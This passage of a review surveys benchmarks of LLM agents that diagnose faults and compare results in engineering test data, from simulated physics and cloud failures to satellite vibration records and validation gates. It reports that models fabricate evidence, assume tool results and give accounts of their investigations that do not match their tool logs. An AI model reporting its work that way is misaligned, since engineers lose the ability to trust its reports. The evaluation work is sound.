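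A single accuracy figure also mixes false alarms with missed changes. The paper separates these errors in confusion matrices, which count each combination of true and predicted answers. If the answers were about equally common, only about 28 of the 150 recordings in each condition were unchanged, which is too few to estimate the false alarm rate precisely.

### Exact calculation and uncertain diagnosis

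TraceBench mixes calculation with diagnosis. *How Do LLMs Reason About Distributed Systems Logs?* (Georgiev, Hydher and colleagues, 2026) tested the two separately, using computer logs.

For the calculation part, the researchers simulated four processes that send each other messages. Every log entry carries four counters, one per process, which record how much of each process's history could have influenced the event. Suppose Alice sends a message at [2,0,0,0] and Bob receives it at [2,2,0,0]. None of Alice's counters is higher than Bob's and one is lower, so Alice's event came first. If Dave has an event at [0,0,0,3], one of his counters is higher than Bob's and two are lower, so neither event can have influenced the other, and the two are called concurrent.

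The models had to count the concurrent pairs of events in a log. They also had to find the latest consistent state of the whole system, and the latest consistent set of saved checkpoints it could restart from. Each question has one exact answer. The 26 logs ranged from 100 to 50,000 events, and a log of 100 events has 4,950 pairs to compare.

GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.7 together gave 226 exact answers out of 234. When they succeeded, they loaded the log as a file and wrote a short script to compute the result. DeepSeek, which could not run code, got none of the 26 counts right, although it often acknowledged that its answer was probably wrong. Gemini 3.5 Flash sometimes wrote a script and sometimes worked through the text, and without a script it was often confidently wrong. Seven smaller models, run without tools, produced no correct counts. The study did not test any model both with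 and without the ability to run code, so it does not prove that scripts caused the difference, but the pattern is hard to explain otherwise.

The diagnosis part used 16 short logs from a simulated wireless network of five or six devices. Fourteen logs contained one fault each and two contained none. A diagnosis counted as correct only if it gave the right type of fault, the right devices and a starting time within 15 seconds of the true one.

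| Model | Exact answers to calculation questions, out of 78 | Complete diagnoses, out of 16 | Correct fault type, out of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76 | 8 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 74 | 8 | 11 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76 | 5 | 8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 48 | 6 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 17 | 4 | 10 |

The models whose calculations over 50,000 events were almost perfect failed at least half of the diagnoses on logs short enough to read. Strict scoring explains part of the gap, since the most common mistake was getting the starting time wrong. But GPT-5.5 got the type of fault wrong in 6 of 14 cases. A correct calculation in an agent's report is therefore no reason to trust the agent's diagnosis.

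None of the five models fully diagnosed a "silent cycle", a fault in which two devices each try to route messages through the other. Four named the right fault and devices but got the start time wrong. The main symptom of a silent cycle is that expected messages stop appearing. Missing entries also matter in test-bench data, for example when a sensor stops recording halfway through a run.

### Sixteen ways to reason badly

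Engineers can catch a wrong diagnosis more easily if they know what kind of mistake to look for. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) catalogues the mistakes that models make when they diagnose failures in cloud software, where a fault in one component can cause symptoms several components away.

The researchers gave six openly available models 300 faults in two applications, which produced 48,000 runs across all the variations. Each model received a list of alerts and either a map of how the components depend on each other or tools to explore one. It then had to rank the three most likely causes. The researchers read samples of the models' work to develop a list of reasoning failures, then used GPT-5 to label 3,073 runs. Two of the researchers checked 30 of the labelled runs and reported an agreement of 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected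 by chance.

| Group | Failure | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| General | Fabricated evidence | Cites an alert or measurement that does not exist |
| General | Insufficient evidence | Bases a claim on real but weak or vague evidence |
| General | Wrong order of events | Names a cause that came after its effect |
| General | Unsupported causal link | Claims a connection that nothing in the data or the map supports |
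| General | Anchoring | Settles on one explanation early and neglects others |
| General | Invalid inference | Commits a logical fallacy, such as generalising from one case |
| General | Contradiction | Makes statements that cannot both be true |
| Diagnostic | Misread measurement | Treats falling memory use as a sign of high memory use, for example |
| Diagnostic | Confused source | Blames the component that reported the problem |
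| Diagnostic | Unjustified precision | Blames one copy of a service when the evidence fits every copy |
| Diagnostic | Arbitrary choice of evidence | Pursues some alerts and ignores earlier or more frequent ones |
| Procedural | Failure to update | Keeps a claim after later evidence contradicts it |
| Procedural | Imagined tool result | Assumes what a tool would return and treats it as fact |
| Procedural | Excessive speculation | Theorises at length instead of checking |
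| Procedural | Repetition | Repeats its plans without making progress |
| Procedural | Arithmetic error | Miscalculates a figure that affects the diagnosis |

An average run contained 4.6 of these failures when the model answered in one pass and 4.8 or 5.1 when it worked as an agent, depending on the set-up. The University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* identifies fabricated evidence and insufficient evidence as the two most common failures, while arithmetic errors were rare.

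In one example of fabricated evidence, a model cites a rise in disk activity on a database when no such alert exists. The warm inlet water in the invented pump report is the same kind of error, because nobody measured the water's temperature. If the report had instead named the new seal as the cause, citing only the falling pressure, the evidence would have been real but insufficient. A program can catch fabricated evidence by searching the record for every alert or measurement the agent cites. Insufficient evidence is harder to catch automatically, because somebody has to judge what else could have caused the same readings.

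Timestamps also allow a simple check of whether a proposed cause came before its effect. In another example, a model attributes memory problems that began at 12:15 to a background save that started at 12:20.

Anchoring, repetition, arbitrary choice of evidence and failure to update were the four failures most clearly associated with wrong answers. When one of them was present, a correct answer was at least 45% less likely than when it was absent. This is a correlation, and difficult faults may cause both bad reasoning and wrong answers. Insufficient evidence was common but did not predict a wrong answer. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, since a response can contain a correct first guess and a badly supported third one.

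*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports that diagnostic agents also abandon their stated plans, sometimes because they conclude too early that they have found the cause. An engineer reviewing an agent's work should therefore check the log of tool calls rather than rely on the agent's account of the investigation.

Riddell and colleagues reported low accuracy. In the easier application, the best model's first answer had both the right component and the right type of fault 31% of the time. In the harder one, which had 60 components and 15 types of fault, the best result was 3.5%. But the models had between 3 and 104 billion parameters and were already well behind the best commercial ones, so the catalogue of mistakes is likely to stay useful for longer than the scores.

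The models received alerts rather than raw measurements, and a conventional program raised an alert only when a value was more than three standard deviations from the average. In the second pump campaign, the run minimums have an average of 51.2 bar and a standard deviation of 0.47 bar, so this rule would flag a low pressure only below about 49.8 bar. That is already under the acceptance limit of 50.0 bar, so an agent that relied on such alerts would not learn that the pressure was falling.

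### Cloud failures and newer models

Agents have scored very low on the best-known benchmark in this field, Microsoft's *OpenRCA* (2025), which consists of 335 failures from three business software systems, with 68 gigabytes of logs and measurements. When it came out in January 2025, the best agent, based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 11.3% of the cases. The *OpenRCA* page on LLM Stats, a site that tracks model scores, now lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 34.9%. A case counts as solved only if every element of the answer matches, so a model that finds the right component but the wrong fault gets no credit.

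Higher scores on OpenRCA can come from supplied diagnostic rules as well as from better models. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) identifies RCAFlow as the strongest previously published system and notes that its knowledge base comes from a file of diagnostic rules distributed with OpenRCA's own agent. Engineers who write good rules for their own test bench might get a similar benefit, but they could not expect it from the model alone.

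A correct answer can also be a lucky guess. To help detect this, Fang, Yang and colleagues released OpenRCA 2.0 in June 2026, with 500 cases that record how each fault spread from its origin to the symptoms. According to *DataTrace* (2026), a later benchmark for faults in data systems, OpenRCA 2.0 showed that many correct identifications were not properly grounded in the evidence. On a test bench, a lucky guess gives engineers confidence in an agent that may be wrong about the next failure, and it puts an unsupported argument into the failure report.

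The most recent models have been tested on a different benchmark, Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026). It has 59 incidents in cloud systems, and for each one the agent must list the components that caused it. An agent that misses any true cause scores zero for that incident. If it finds them all, its score is the share of its list that is correct. For example, if an incident has two causes and the agent lists both along with two other components, it scores 50%. At the launch in May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 46%.

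GPT-5.6 Sol leads Artificial Analysis's current leaderboard with 56.2%, followed by Step 5 Preview with 55.6% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 52.5%. The best score has risen by about nine points since the launch but still leaves much room for error. The newer GPT-6 Astra took the fewest steps, about 13 per incident, but is not among the top three.

Longer investigations did not produce better answers. In the May results, Gemini 3.1 Pro took 83 steps per incident and scored 30%, while GPT-5.5 took 31 steps and scored 46%. Agents that kept searching tended to add symptoms and side effects to their lists of causes. A long record of tool calls is not evidence that the diagnosis is right, though it can look thorough to a reviewer.

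*ORCA-Bench*, by Gong, Choi and colleagues, is even harder. It has 1,079 tasks on a running online shop made up of 19 services, including control tasks with no injected fault. At medium difficulty, the best of five leading models found every cause in only 25.3% of incidents. When the agent started from a vague report such as "users are reporting site issues", the best result was 10%. The models often blamed the most visible symptom instead of its origin, and the weakest model proposed an implausible cause in about 40% of incidents. Removing the source code lowered accuracy by 9 to 16 points, which fits TraceBench's finding that agents need to know how a system works. Traversal, the company behind the benchmark, sells diagnostic software and so has an interest in showing that general models struggle, which is a reason to look for independent replication but not to ignore the result.

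### Real robots and doubtful answers

These benchmarks all concern software or simulations. *Diagnosing Robotics Systems Issues with Large Language Models* (Herrmann, Gopinath and colleagues, 2024) introduced SysDiagBench, which is based on problems with real industrial equipment. It contains 2,585 support tickets for ABB robots, collected over ten years. A model receives the customer's description of the problem and the robot's log files, and must write down the cause.

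The old tickets seldom stated the cause, so the researchers had GPT-4 extract it from the engineers' later discussion and the final resolution, to serve as the reference answer. They then asked ten ABB experts to work on a selection of tickets and assess the reference answers. The experts judged only 49% of them correct or possibly correct.

The experts did not agree well with one another either. The correlation between different experts' ratings of the same answers was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and experts were highly confident in their own diagnosis only 32% of the time. Measuring an agent against old failure reports is likely to run into the same problem, since a closed report may record the repair that worked rather than the cause.

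Another model compared each answer with the reference and rated the similarity from 1 to 10. GPT-4 averaged 2.52, and a much smaller model that the researchers had trained on ABB's own tickets averaged 3.27. These scores are low, but they cannot be read as error rates because half of the references are in doubt. Both models are also several generations old. The more durable result is that training on a company's own records let a small model beat a much larger one.

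### How far the scores carry over to a test bench

A test engineer cannot take any of these percentages as an agent's error rate in diagnosing a pump or a brake, because cloud failures spread through calls between programs, while a mechanical fault shows up in pressure, temperature and vibration. Agents will probably still make some of the same mistakes. An agent may blame a pressure gauge for the problem it reports, just as it may blame a web service, and it can invent measurements in either setting.

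TraceBench has the right kind of data, but its faults are too simple. Every parameter change happens in a single step, whereas seals and bearings usually wear gradually. At most one thing goes wrong at a time, and the agent knows the possible causes in advance. The fault is also always in the machine, but in practice engineers must first ask whether a sensor or the test set-up is to blame. Bendinelli and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence of readiness for complex industrial use.

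Averages can hide large differences even within one benchmark. *What a Pooled Leaderboard Does Not Say* (Hu, Liu and Fu, 2026) audited 16 diagnostic methods and criticised scores that combine several systems without showing which systems a method leads on. In TraceBench, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 59% at high noise, but it got 84% of the sliding-block recordings right and only 44% of those with the mass between two walls. Both are simple systems that a physics student could analyse.

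Apart from the current ITBench-AA leaderboard, however, the results here mostly come from models released before the summer of 2026, some of them in 2024, and newer models would probably do better. Bendinelli and colleagues have published their data and code, so a team can run TraceBench on the model it intends to use. But public tasks may end up in a model's training data, which would inflate its score. ITBench-AA keeps 19 of its 59 incidents private for comparison.

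The method is the safest part of these benchmarks to reuse. A company can introduce known faults into a test rig, for example by partly closing a valve, loosening a sensor or fitting a worn seal, and mix those runs with runs on the unchanged rig. It should also keep some runs where the recorded data are not enough to identify the cause, and count "cannot tell" as the right answer for them. The company would learn more about its own agent from even 50 such runs than from any of the published scores.

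## Benchmarks on comparing results and answering engineering questions

Engineers also ask agents about tests that passed, for example whether performance has changed since the last campaign, and ask them to look up alarms in manuals. Few researchers have measured how often agents answer such questions correctly on engineering test data, so much of the evidence comes from related material such as energy records, car manuals and aircraft maintenance exams.

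### How a trend comparison can go wrong

Suppose a second pump of the same design goes through two campaigns, A and B, with 12 endurance runs in each. The outlet pressure must again be at least 50.0 bar, and an engineer asks the agent whether the pressure has dropped. The agent has to do the following:

1. Select the runs. If the query includes a run that somebody aborted after two minutes, its lowest pressure may be high only because the pump never got hot. Leaving out a run with a strange reading may remove the evidence of a fault.
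2. Match the configurations. Campaign B may have used a larger nozzle or a slower motor, and either could lower the pressure without any wear in the pump.
3. Convert the units. Two columns can both carry the label "bar" and still not be comparable.
4. Align the signals. Suppose the agent uses the motor speed to find the period of steady running, but the speed logger's clock is five seconds behind the pressure logger's. The agent then includes the last seconds of start-up, when the pressure is still building, and reports a minimum that is too low.
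5. Compute the result. The agent may average the pressure over each run although the criterion concerns the lowest value.
6. Describe the result. A correct number can still come with a misleading sentence.

Suppose that the agent gets the first five steps right, apart from the units, and obtains these figures for the lowest pressure in each run:

| | Campaign A | Campaign B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 12 | 12 |
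| Average | 52.1 bar | 51.6 bar |
| Standard deviation | 0.6 bar | 0.7 bar |

The average has dropped by 0.5 bar. With so few runs, some of this may be chance, so a statistician would put a 95% confidence interval around it:

0.5 ± 2.07 × √(0.6²/12 + 0.7²/12) = 0.5 ± 0.55

The factor 2.07 is the usual one for two groups of 12. The interval runs from about −0.05 to 1.05 bar, so "no significant change" is a defensible summary because the interval includes zero. But it also includes a drop of 1 bar, about half of the 2.1 bar between campaign A's average and the limit. The data therefore don't rule out a real change in the pump, though a reader could mistake the summary for evidence that there was none.

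The distance from the limit looks more worrying. The average run minimum was (52.1 − 50.0)/0.6 = 3.5 standard deviations above the limit in campaign A, but only (51.6 − 50.0)/0.7 = 2.3 in campaign B. If the run minimums follow a normal distribution, about one run in 4,300 would fail in campaign A and about one in 90 in campaign B. These figures are rough because, with 12 runs, the true standard deviation in campaign B could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.2 bar. Still, a review board would want to know that failures may have become nearly 50 times more likely, which a report that gives only "no significant change" would omit.

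Gauge pressure is measured relative to the surrounding air, while absolute pressure is measured from a vacuum and is therefore about 1 bar higher. If the team logged campaign A as absolute and campaign B as gauge, B's average on the absolute scale is 52.6 bar, and the pressure rose by 0.5 bar from A to B instead of falling. If the limit is a gauge pressure, A's true average was only 51.1 bar, or 1.8 standard deviations above the limit, so A was closer to failing than B even though it had looked safer.

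An error of 1 bar in 52 is harder to notice than the mix-up of newtons and pounds-force in the GKN example, because every reading here is still plausible. The agent can find the error only if the records state the type of pressure and it checks them, or if an engineer knows which sensor each campaign used.

### Questions about measured signals

Weng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *TemporalBench*, tested questions of this kind on 191 time series, which are sequences of measurements over time. The series came from retail, healthcare, energy and a physical system. Some of the 2,775 tasks asked a model to describe what a series had done, for instance whether it had a trend or an anomaly. Others asked it to relate the series to a written context, such as by comparing two periods or finding a delayed effect. Fixed rules computed the right answers from the data. GPT-4o, prompted directly without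 tools, gave these shares of correct answers:

| Data | Describing the series | Relating it to written context |
|---|---|---|
| Retail | 63.6% | 2.9% |
| Energy | 67.5% | 34.8% |
| Healthcare | 46.8% | 36.6% |
| Physical system | 13.3% | 35.2% |

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and a current model would probably do much better, but the same kinds of question may still be the harder ones. With each of four underlying models, most agents had trouble comparing periods and judging the difference between them, but were better at recognising peaks and combined effects. Comparing two test campaigns is the harder kind of task.

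Some errors may also come from differing definitions. A model that counts a small slope as a trend is marked wrong if the benchmark's threshold for a trend is higher. An engineer's request can be ambiguous in the same way, so it helps to write "a fall of more than 0.3 bar over the campaign" instead of "a trend".

Running the model in an agent framework did not reliably improve its performance. On descriptions of the physical system, the four frameworks scored between 10% and 29%, compared with 13% for the model alone. Accurate numerical forecasts did not reliably accompany correct judgements about what a series would do next. Weng and colleagues excluded questions whose correct label was "uncertain" from the accuracy scores, so these results, like TraceBench's, do not show whether a model recognises when the data are insufficient to answer the question.

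One remedy is to have the LLM plan the analysis and other programs do the computation. In *LLM Agents for Time-Series*, Chen, Qin and colleagues (2026) found that this design is common among the 47 papers they surveyed, because models trained on text do not handle quantitative operations reliably. They also warn that an early error can invalidate everything after it. Many systems therefore log the data they retrieved and the output of each tool. For the pump, a useful log would contain the run numbers, the type of pressure and the time window for each run, so that an engineer could check the selection without repeating the calculation.

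Database queries need the same scrutiny, because a database rejects a query with a syntax error but runs a valid query that retrieves the wrong data. Suppose the agent has to report the average lowest pressure for campaign B along with any alarms, and joins the table of runs to a table with one row per alarm. Run 7, with a lowest pressure of 50.4 bar, set off five alarms and so appears five times, while every other run appears once. The average comes out at 51.3 bar instead of 51.6. Counting the rows would expose the mistake, since there should be 12 and there are 16.

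This limits what engineers can conclude from the near-perfect calculations on computer logs that Georgiev and colleagues reported. Their questions specified exactly what to count, unlike an engineer's question about "the pressure".

### Reading values from plots

Old test reports often contain curves only as images, and an agent may also plot data to look at its shape. General tests of vision give some reason for caution. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 text and image prompts that people find easy, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try.

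The average for those five models fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026) in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with images than with text.

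Small error rates add up when a comparison depends on many readings. An agent might have to read the lowest pressure from 24 plots, one for each pump run. If it had a 97% chance of reading each plot correctly and its errors were independent, it would have only a 48% chance of getting all 24 right.

Models also showed consistent weaknesses on *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 short visual questions that are easy for people. Neither benchmark is specific to engineering plots, so an engineer cannot use either to estimate how well a model reads a pressure curve.

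Plots do not clearly help with interpretation either. Weng and colleagues gave a GPT-4o agent a plot of each series, a set of computed features such as slopes, or both. They report consistent improvements on the physical system, but their figures are mixed. Adding both raised the agent's score on predictions from 46% to 53%, but adding either one alone lowered it. On questions that involved written context, the plot alone lowered the score from 44% to 40%.

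If the original data file exists, a program should read the values from it, and the plot can be used to see the shape of the curve. If only the image is available, a person should check every value that matters, as well as the scale and units on the axes.

### How an agent finds a passage in a document

A question such as "What does the manual require after a vibration alarm?" needs text instead of numbers. The manuals, reports and notes for a product are usually too long for the context window, so many systems use retrieval to pick out a few passages:

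1. A program cuts the documents into short passages.
2. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings should get similar vectors.
3. When a question arrives, the embedding model turns it into a vector too, and a program ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to it.
4. The program puts the best few passages into the context window along with the question, and the LLM writes an answer.

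A common measure of closeness between vectors a and b is the cosine similarity, (a · b)/(|a| |b|), which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the question "Has this pump ever had a vibration alarm?" is encoded as (0.9, 0.4). The manual's definition of the vibration alarm is encoded as (0.8, 0.5), which has a similarity of 0.99 to the question. A technician's note, "rattled badly in run 7, horn went off for a bit", is encoded as (0.3, 0.9), which has a similarity of 0.67. The definition ranks first because it uses the same words as the question, but the note contains the answer. If enough other passages score above 0.67, the LLM never receives the note and may answer no.

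Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *CAMB*, built 50 civil aircraft maintenance cases from real troubleshooting on Boeing 737 and Airbus A320 aircraft. They tested whether eight embedding models could find the causes in each case among the texts from all the cases. The best model found at least one reference answer in 16 of the 50 cases. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these models recognise similar meaning well but are limited in finding the right facts.

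The LLMs also had trouble with similar entries. In another task, they had to decide whether a fault description matched an entry in a maintenance manual. For every true match, the dataset contained three near misses, so a program that always answered "no match" would be right 75% of the time. Eight of the 13 model versions scored below that, and the best, DeepSeek R1, scored 87%. An LLM used to match test failures to known faults is likely to confuse entries that sound alike.

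The models answered the benchmark's 7,969 multiple-choice questions without the manuals, and the best overall score was 69%. Scores varied by aircraft. The best model got 82% on the A320's mechanical systems, but no model reached 60% on the Hawker 800XP, a business jet. This may be because less training text is available about the smaller aircraft. Models would probably do even worse on a company's own prototype, since almost nothing about it is public. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

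### Choosing among similar records

A model can pick the wrong records even when all the candidates are in its context window. Shoaib, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LOGIC* with 168 invented requests about aircraft wiring revisions. Each revision contained 4, 16 or 64 changes, and the request referred to only some of them. For example, an engineer might ask about moving a connector pin when the same revision also includes a thicker wire and a new piece of equipment. The model had to select the relevant changes or decline to answer.

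The researchers scored the selections with F1, which combines the share of selected changes that were right with the share of right changes that the model selected. A perfect score is 1. These are the results on 96 requests that contained recognisable names or values:

| Method | 4 changes | 16 changes | 64 changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.51 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.98 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
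| Mistral-7B | 0.89 | 0.65 | 0.44 |
| Text matching without an LLM | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The text-matching program selects a change if the request contains a name or value found only in that change's record. It scored perfectly partly because the researchers had put such names and values into the requests. On 12 other requests, which described a change only by its connections to other parts, the program scored 0 and the LLMs scored 0.50 to 0.64.

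For a comparison of pump campaigns, this favours asking for runs by number and selecting them with an ordinary query. A description such as "the runs after we changed the seal" may need an LLM, but then an engineer should check the list of runs before the agent computes anything. The three models have only 7 to 8 billion parameters and are far behind the best commercial ones. Companies may still choose models of this size because they can run them on their own computers and keep design data in-house.

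Another 24 requests were ambiguous, contradictory, incomplete or about a change that did not exist, so the models should have declined them. Qwen declined ten, while Llama and Mistral declined none, each producing a report for 20 requests and unusable output for the other four. The researchers then tried blocking every report in which none of the selected changes had a unique match in the request. With this rule, every model declined 16 of the 24 requests, but the share of valid requests that received a report fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. For each model, the rule still missed four of the six contradictory requests, because a request can contain a matching name even if it makes no sense as a whole.

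Shoaib and colleagues also warn that software must not turn a refusal into a report of "no impact". The same mistake is possible when an agent searches test data. If a query for vibration alarms fails, or the agent cannot tell which pump the engineer means, "no alarms found" would look like a finding about the pump even though the agent has not searched its records.

### Answers that leave out a warning

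An accurate answer can still be dangerous if it leaves out important information. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) reports a contest to find such omissions in assistants that answer drivers' questions from a car manual. For example, if a driver asks how to turn on adaptive cruise control in bad weather, an answer fails if it explains the buttons but omits the warning that weather can obstruct the system.

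Four teams wrote programs that generated questions likely to make the assistants omit a warning. The organisers also ran a simpler baseline, in which an LLM wrote natural-sounding questions about randomly chosen warnings. They tested an open-source assistant and one supplied by BMW, each with two manuals and two LLMs. The table gives the share of questions for which the assistant omitted a relevant warning, for each manual. Of the competing programs, Exida, from the company of the same name, had the highest average failure rate.

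| Assistant | LLM | Baseline questions | Exida's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-source | GPT-4o-mini | 35%, 34% | 65%, 67% |
| Open-source | GPT-5-Chat | 30%, 38% | 73%, 88% |
| BMW | GPT-4o-mini | 23%, 24% | 45%, 45% |
| BMW | GPT-5-Chat | 20%, 21% | 37%, 37% |

Exida's figures come from questions designed to cause failures, so they are far too high to use as an error rate for normal use. The baseline is closer to ordinary questions, but it also targets warnings, and many questions drivers ask have no warning attached. GPT-4o-mini judged whether a warning was missing. It reached an F1 of 0.82 when the organisers compared its judgements with 1,000 human-checked examples, so some of the recorded failures are probably its mistakes.

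Even so, an omission rate of around 20% in BMW's assistant is high enough to matter, and the newer LLM lowered it by only about three points. The results do not show whether retrieval missed the warning or the LLM received it and left it out. A team that finds omissions in its own assistant should save the retrieved passages, because better search helps only if the warning was not among them.

The engineers at Westermo asked for shorter explanations, which may leave less room for warnings. CRISP, a program compared with Exida, wrote concise questions meant to draw brief replies. On BMW's assistant with GPT-5-Chat, it caused failures 35% and 38% of the time, about as often as Exida, but it caused far fewer elsewhere. This evidence is weak, but a team that asks for brief reports could exempt alarms, anomalies and warnings from the length limit.

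### Complete assistants for spacecraft and medical devices

A working assistant combines several of these tasks, and an error in one can cause errors in the next. *Empowering All-in-Loop Health Management of Spacecraft Power System* (Di, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes one such assistant, SpaceHMchat, which identifies the power system's operating state, runs programs that detect anomalies, names the fault and then retrieves documents to suggest causes and repairs. To test it, the researchers built a ground rig that reproduces a spacecraft power system and injected 17 types of fault into the rig.

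SpaceHMchat identified the operating state correctly in all 50 trial tasks. It followed a decision tree that people had written in advance, with questions such as whether the solar panel voltage is above 1 volt. It completed the anomaly detection step at the first attempt in 49 of the 50 tasks. This shows that it can operate the detection software, but not that the software finds the anomalies. The researchers report no detection accuracy, because it depends on the algorithm the user chooses.

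A 14-billion-parameter model trained on data from the rig named the fault correctly in 89.4% of more than 85,000 samples. The test was much larger than most in this field, and the result suggests that training a model on a company's own measurements can work well for familiar faults. But the model had to choose from a list of known fault types, so the score doesn't show how it would handle a new one.

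The last stage produced 965 citations, of which 939 led to an existing document. The other 26 had lost their source references, although Di and colleagues found the cited content in the document collection and saw no invented material. But they counted a citation as accurate if the document existed, whether or not it supported the sentence. If the assistant mistook a worn-out battery for a broken cable, the retrieval stage would search for cable repairs and might cite only genuine documents about the wrong fault. Di and colleagues count all 50 final answers as helpful, but they do not report how often a wrong diagnosis led to a well-documented wrong repair.

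The SpaceHMchat paper estimates that an expert would need more than 30 minutes for the document search that the assistant completes in about two. It presents the assistant as a copilot for operators rather than a replacement, because aerospace demands high reliability and human control.

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) proposes better measures for the retrieval stage, as part of an assistant that would help maintain the safety files for medical devices such as infusion pumps. The paper presents a design and an evaluation plan but no results. Every statement would come with the assumptions behind it, any sign of weak support, the decision of the expert who reviewed it, and a link to its source document and version. For instance, if a software update changed the timing of an infusion pump's blockage alarm, the assistant would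 retrieve the affected requirements, earlier failure analyses and complaints, and propose changes for experts to accept or reject.

To evaluate the assistant, experts would first write their own analysis of a device, using new or unpublished cases to reduce the risk that the LLM saw the answers in training. The researchers would then measure coverage, the share of the experts' points that the assistant also found, and rate whether each source directly supports, partly supports, does not support, or contradicts the assistant's statement. They plan to compare the full design with an LLM given only a prompt and with one that has ordinary retrieval, to see whether the extra components are worth having.

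These measures would catch different errors on the pump question. The log could directly support the statement "The alarm log contains no vibration alarm for run 7", but the statement could still score badly on coverage because it omits the technician's note about the rattling and the horn, which the experts' analysis includes.

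## Experiments in which verified programs do the calculation

Engineers can reduce the risk of a wrong number by leaving as little of the calculation as possible to the LLM. Several research groups have tested a design in which the model reads text, such as test records or a written procedure, and chooses the settings or steps. Deterministic tools then do the calculation. Each value from the model must pass automatic checks, called validation gates, before any calculation uses it. If a value fails, the software stops or flags the case for a person (escalation).

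In the first pump example, the model would supply only the runs to include, the quantity to compare, its unit and the limit. A program would read the pressures and find the lowest. One gate could compare the model's list of runs with the pressure files on disk. If the model listed ten runs and there were twelve files, the gate would stop the analysis, so the wrong figure of 50.7 bar would never reach the report. This gate would not address the vibration alarm in the technician's notes, which needs a different kind of check.

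### What the division of work achieves

Kodathala and Vunnam (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Solve Engineering Equations?*, tested six models from late 2025 on 100 equations that have to be solved by successive approximation. The models first gave the answers directly. They then wrote down only the equation and a starting guess, and a conventional solver computed the solution. The average relative error fell from 77–126%, depending on the model, to 23–30%.

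The gain was largest in electronics, where small errors grow quickly. In a typical diode circuit at room temperature, a 0.05-volt error changes the calculated current almost sevenfold. An average error of 23% is still far too large for engineering work. It probably comes mostly from wrong equations and poor starting guesses, because the solver can only solve the equation it is given.

A result from another field, the simulation of underground carbon dioxide storage, shows more clearly which part of the work programs need to take over. In *Reliability by Architecture*, Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write simulator input files, with 20 attempts per set-up. Without help, five files had a valid structure and none led to an acceptable simulation. With documentation and working examples, all 20 files had a valid structure, but none led to an acceptable simulation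 because the starting conditions or well pressures were still wrong. Once a program calculated these quantities from the values in the request, all 20 simulations were acceptable. The program contained rules for this type of problem, so the result does not extend to requests they do not cover.

### Reading the records of a vibration test

The most detailed experiment on real test records is in *Language Models Meet Vibration Testing for LEO Constellation Satellites* (Wu, Li and colleagues, Harbin Institute of Technology, 2026), which studied vibration tests on a satellite's two folded solar array wings. A machine shook each wing at a frequency that rose from 5 to 100 hertz. At some frequencies the structure resonated, and parts of it moved much more violently than the machine. Acceleration at every measured point had to stay at or below 65 g (65 times the acceleration of gravity).

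Suppose that one point on the hardware moves ten times as strongly as the test machine at 40 hertz. At the full test level of 8 g it would reach 80 g, so engineers reduce the input around that frequency to 6.5 g or less. They call this notching. Too little notching can damage the hardware, and too much leaves it insufficiently tested. To decide where to notch, engineers first run a sweep at 0.5 g and use it to predict the response at full level.

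The analysis also needs facts from the written records, such as the planned levels, the response limit and which runs were aborted. An earlier version had 20 such conditions written into its code. In the new version, two models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen-plus, read 14 of them from the Chinese test records, as part of a configuration with 76 fields. The calculation uses only some of these fields, and the rest are for checking. The procedure was fixed, and the models did not choose the steps of the analysis or write any of its code, so they had much less freedom than an agent has.

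Each model read five versions of the records: an excerpt, the same excerpt in four pieces, the complete records, the excerpt with a new layout, and the excerpt with new wording and units. It read each version once without giving quotes and once giving a quote for every value, for a total of 20 configurations across all models.

Without the quotes, both models scored an F1 of 0.98 or higher on every version. A conventional program based on search patterns scored 1 on the original excerpt but 0.13 after the layout changed. A company whose records always have the same layout may therefore not need an LLM to read them. People would also notice the conventional program's failure, because it returned almost nothing, whereas the LLMs' mistakes were plausible values.

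### Six gates and what passes them

To test the gates, Wu and colleagues put 16 errors, one at a time, into fields that the calculation uses. The table shows how many of these errors each gate rejected and gives an example of an error that would get past it.

| Gate | What it checks | Errors rejected, out of 16 | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units | The value has an explicit unit, which a program converts | 1 | A limit of 650 g instead of 65 g |
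| Physical plausibility | The values make sense together | 7 | A top input level of 7 g instead of 8 g |
| Verbatim quotes | The quoted words are in the records and contain the value | 10 | One of the three test axes left out |
| Agreement between models | The other model extracted the same value | 15 | A mistake that both models make |
| Measurement files | The value matches the files from the test system | 15 | An error in the files themselves |
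| Range of the trained model | The test levels match those used to train the prediction program | 3 | A limit of 56 g instead of 65 g |

The last gate stops any campaign whose levels differ by more than 2% from 0.5 g and 8 g, because the program that predicts the full-level response was trained only on sweeps at those two levels. Its predictions for a test at 12 g, for example, would have no basis.

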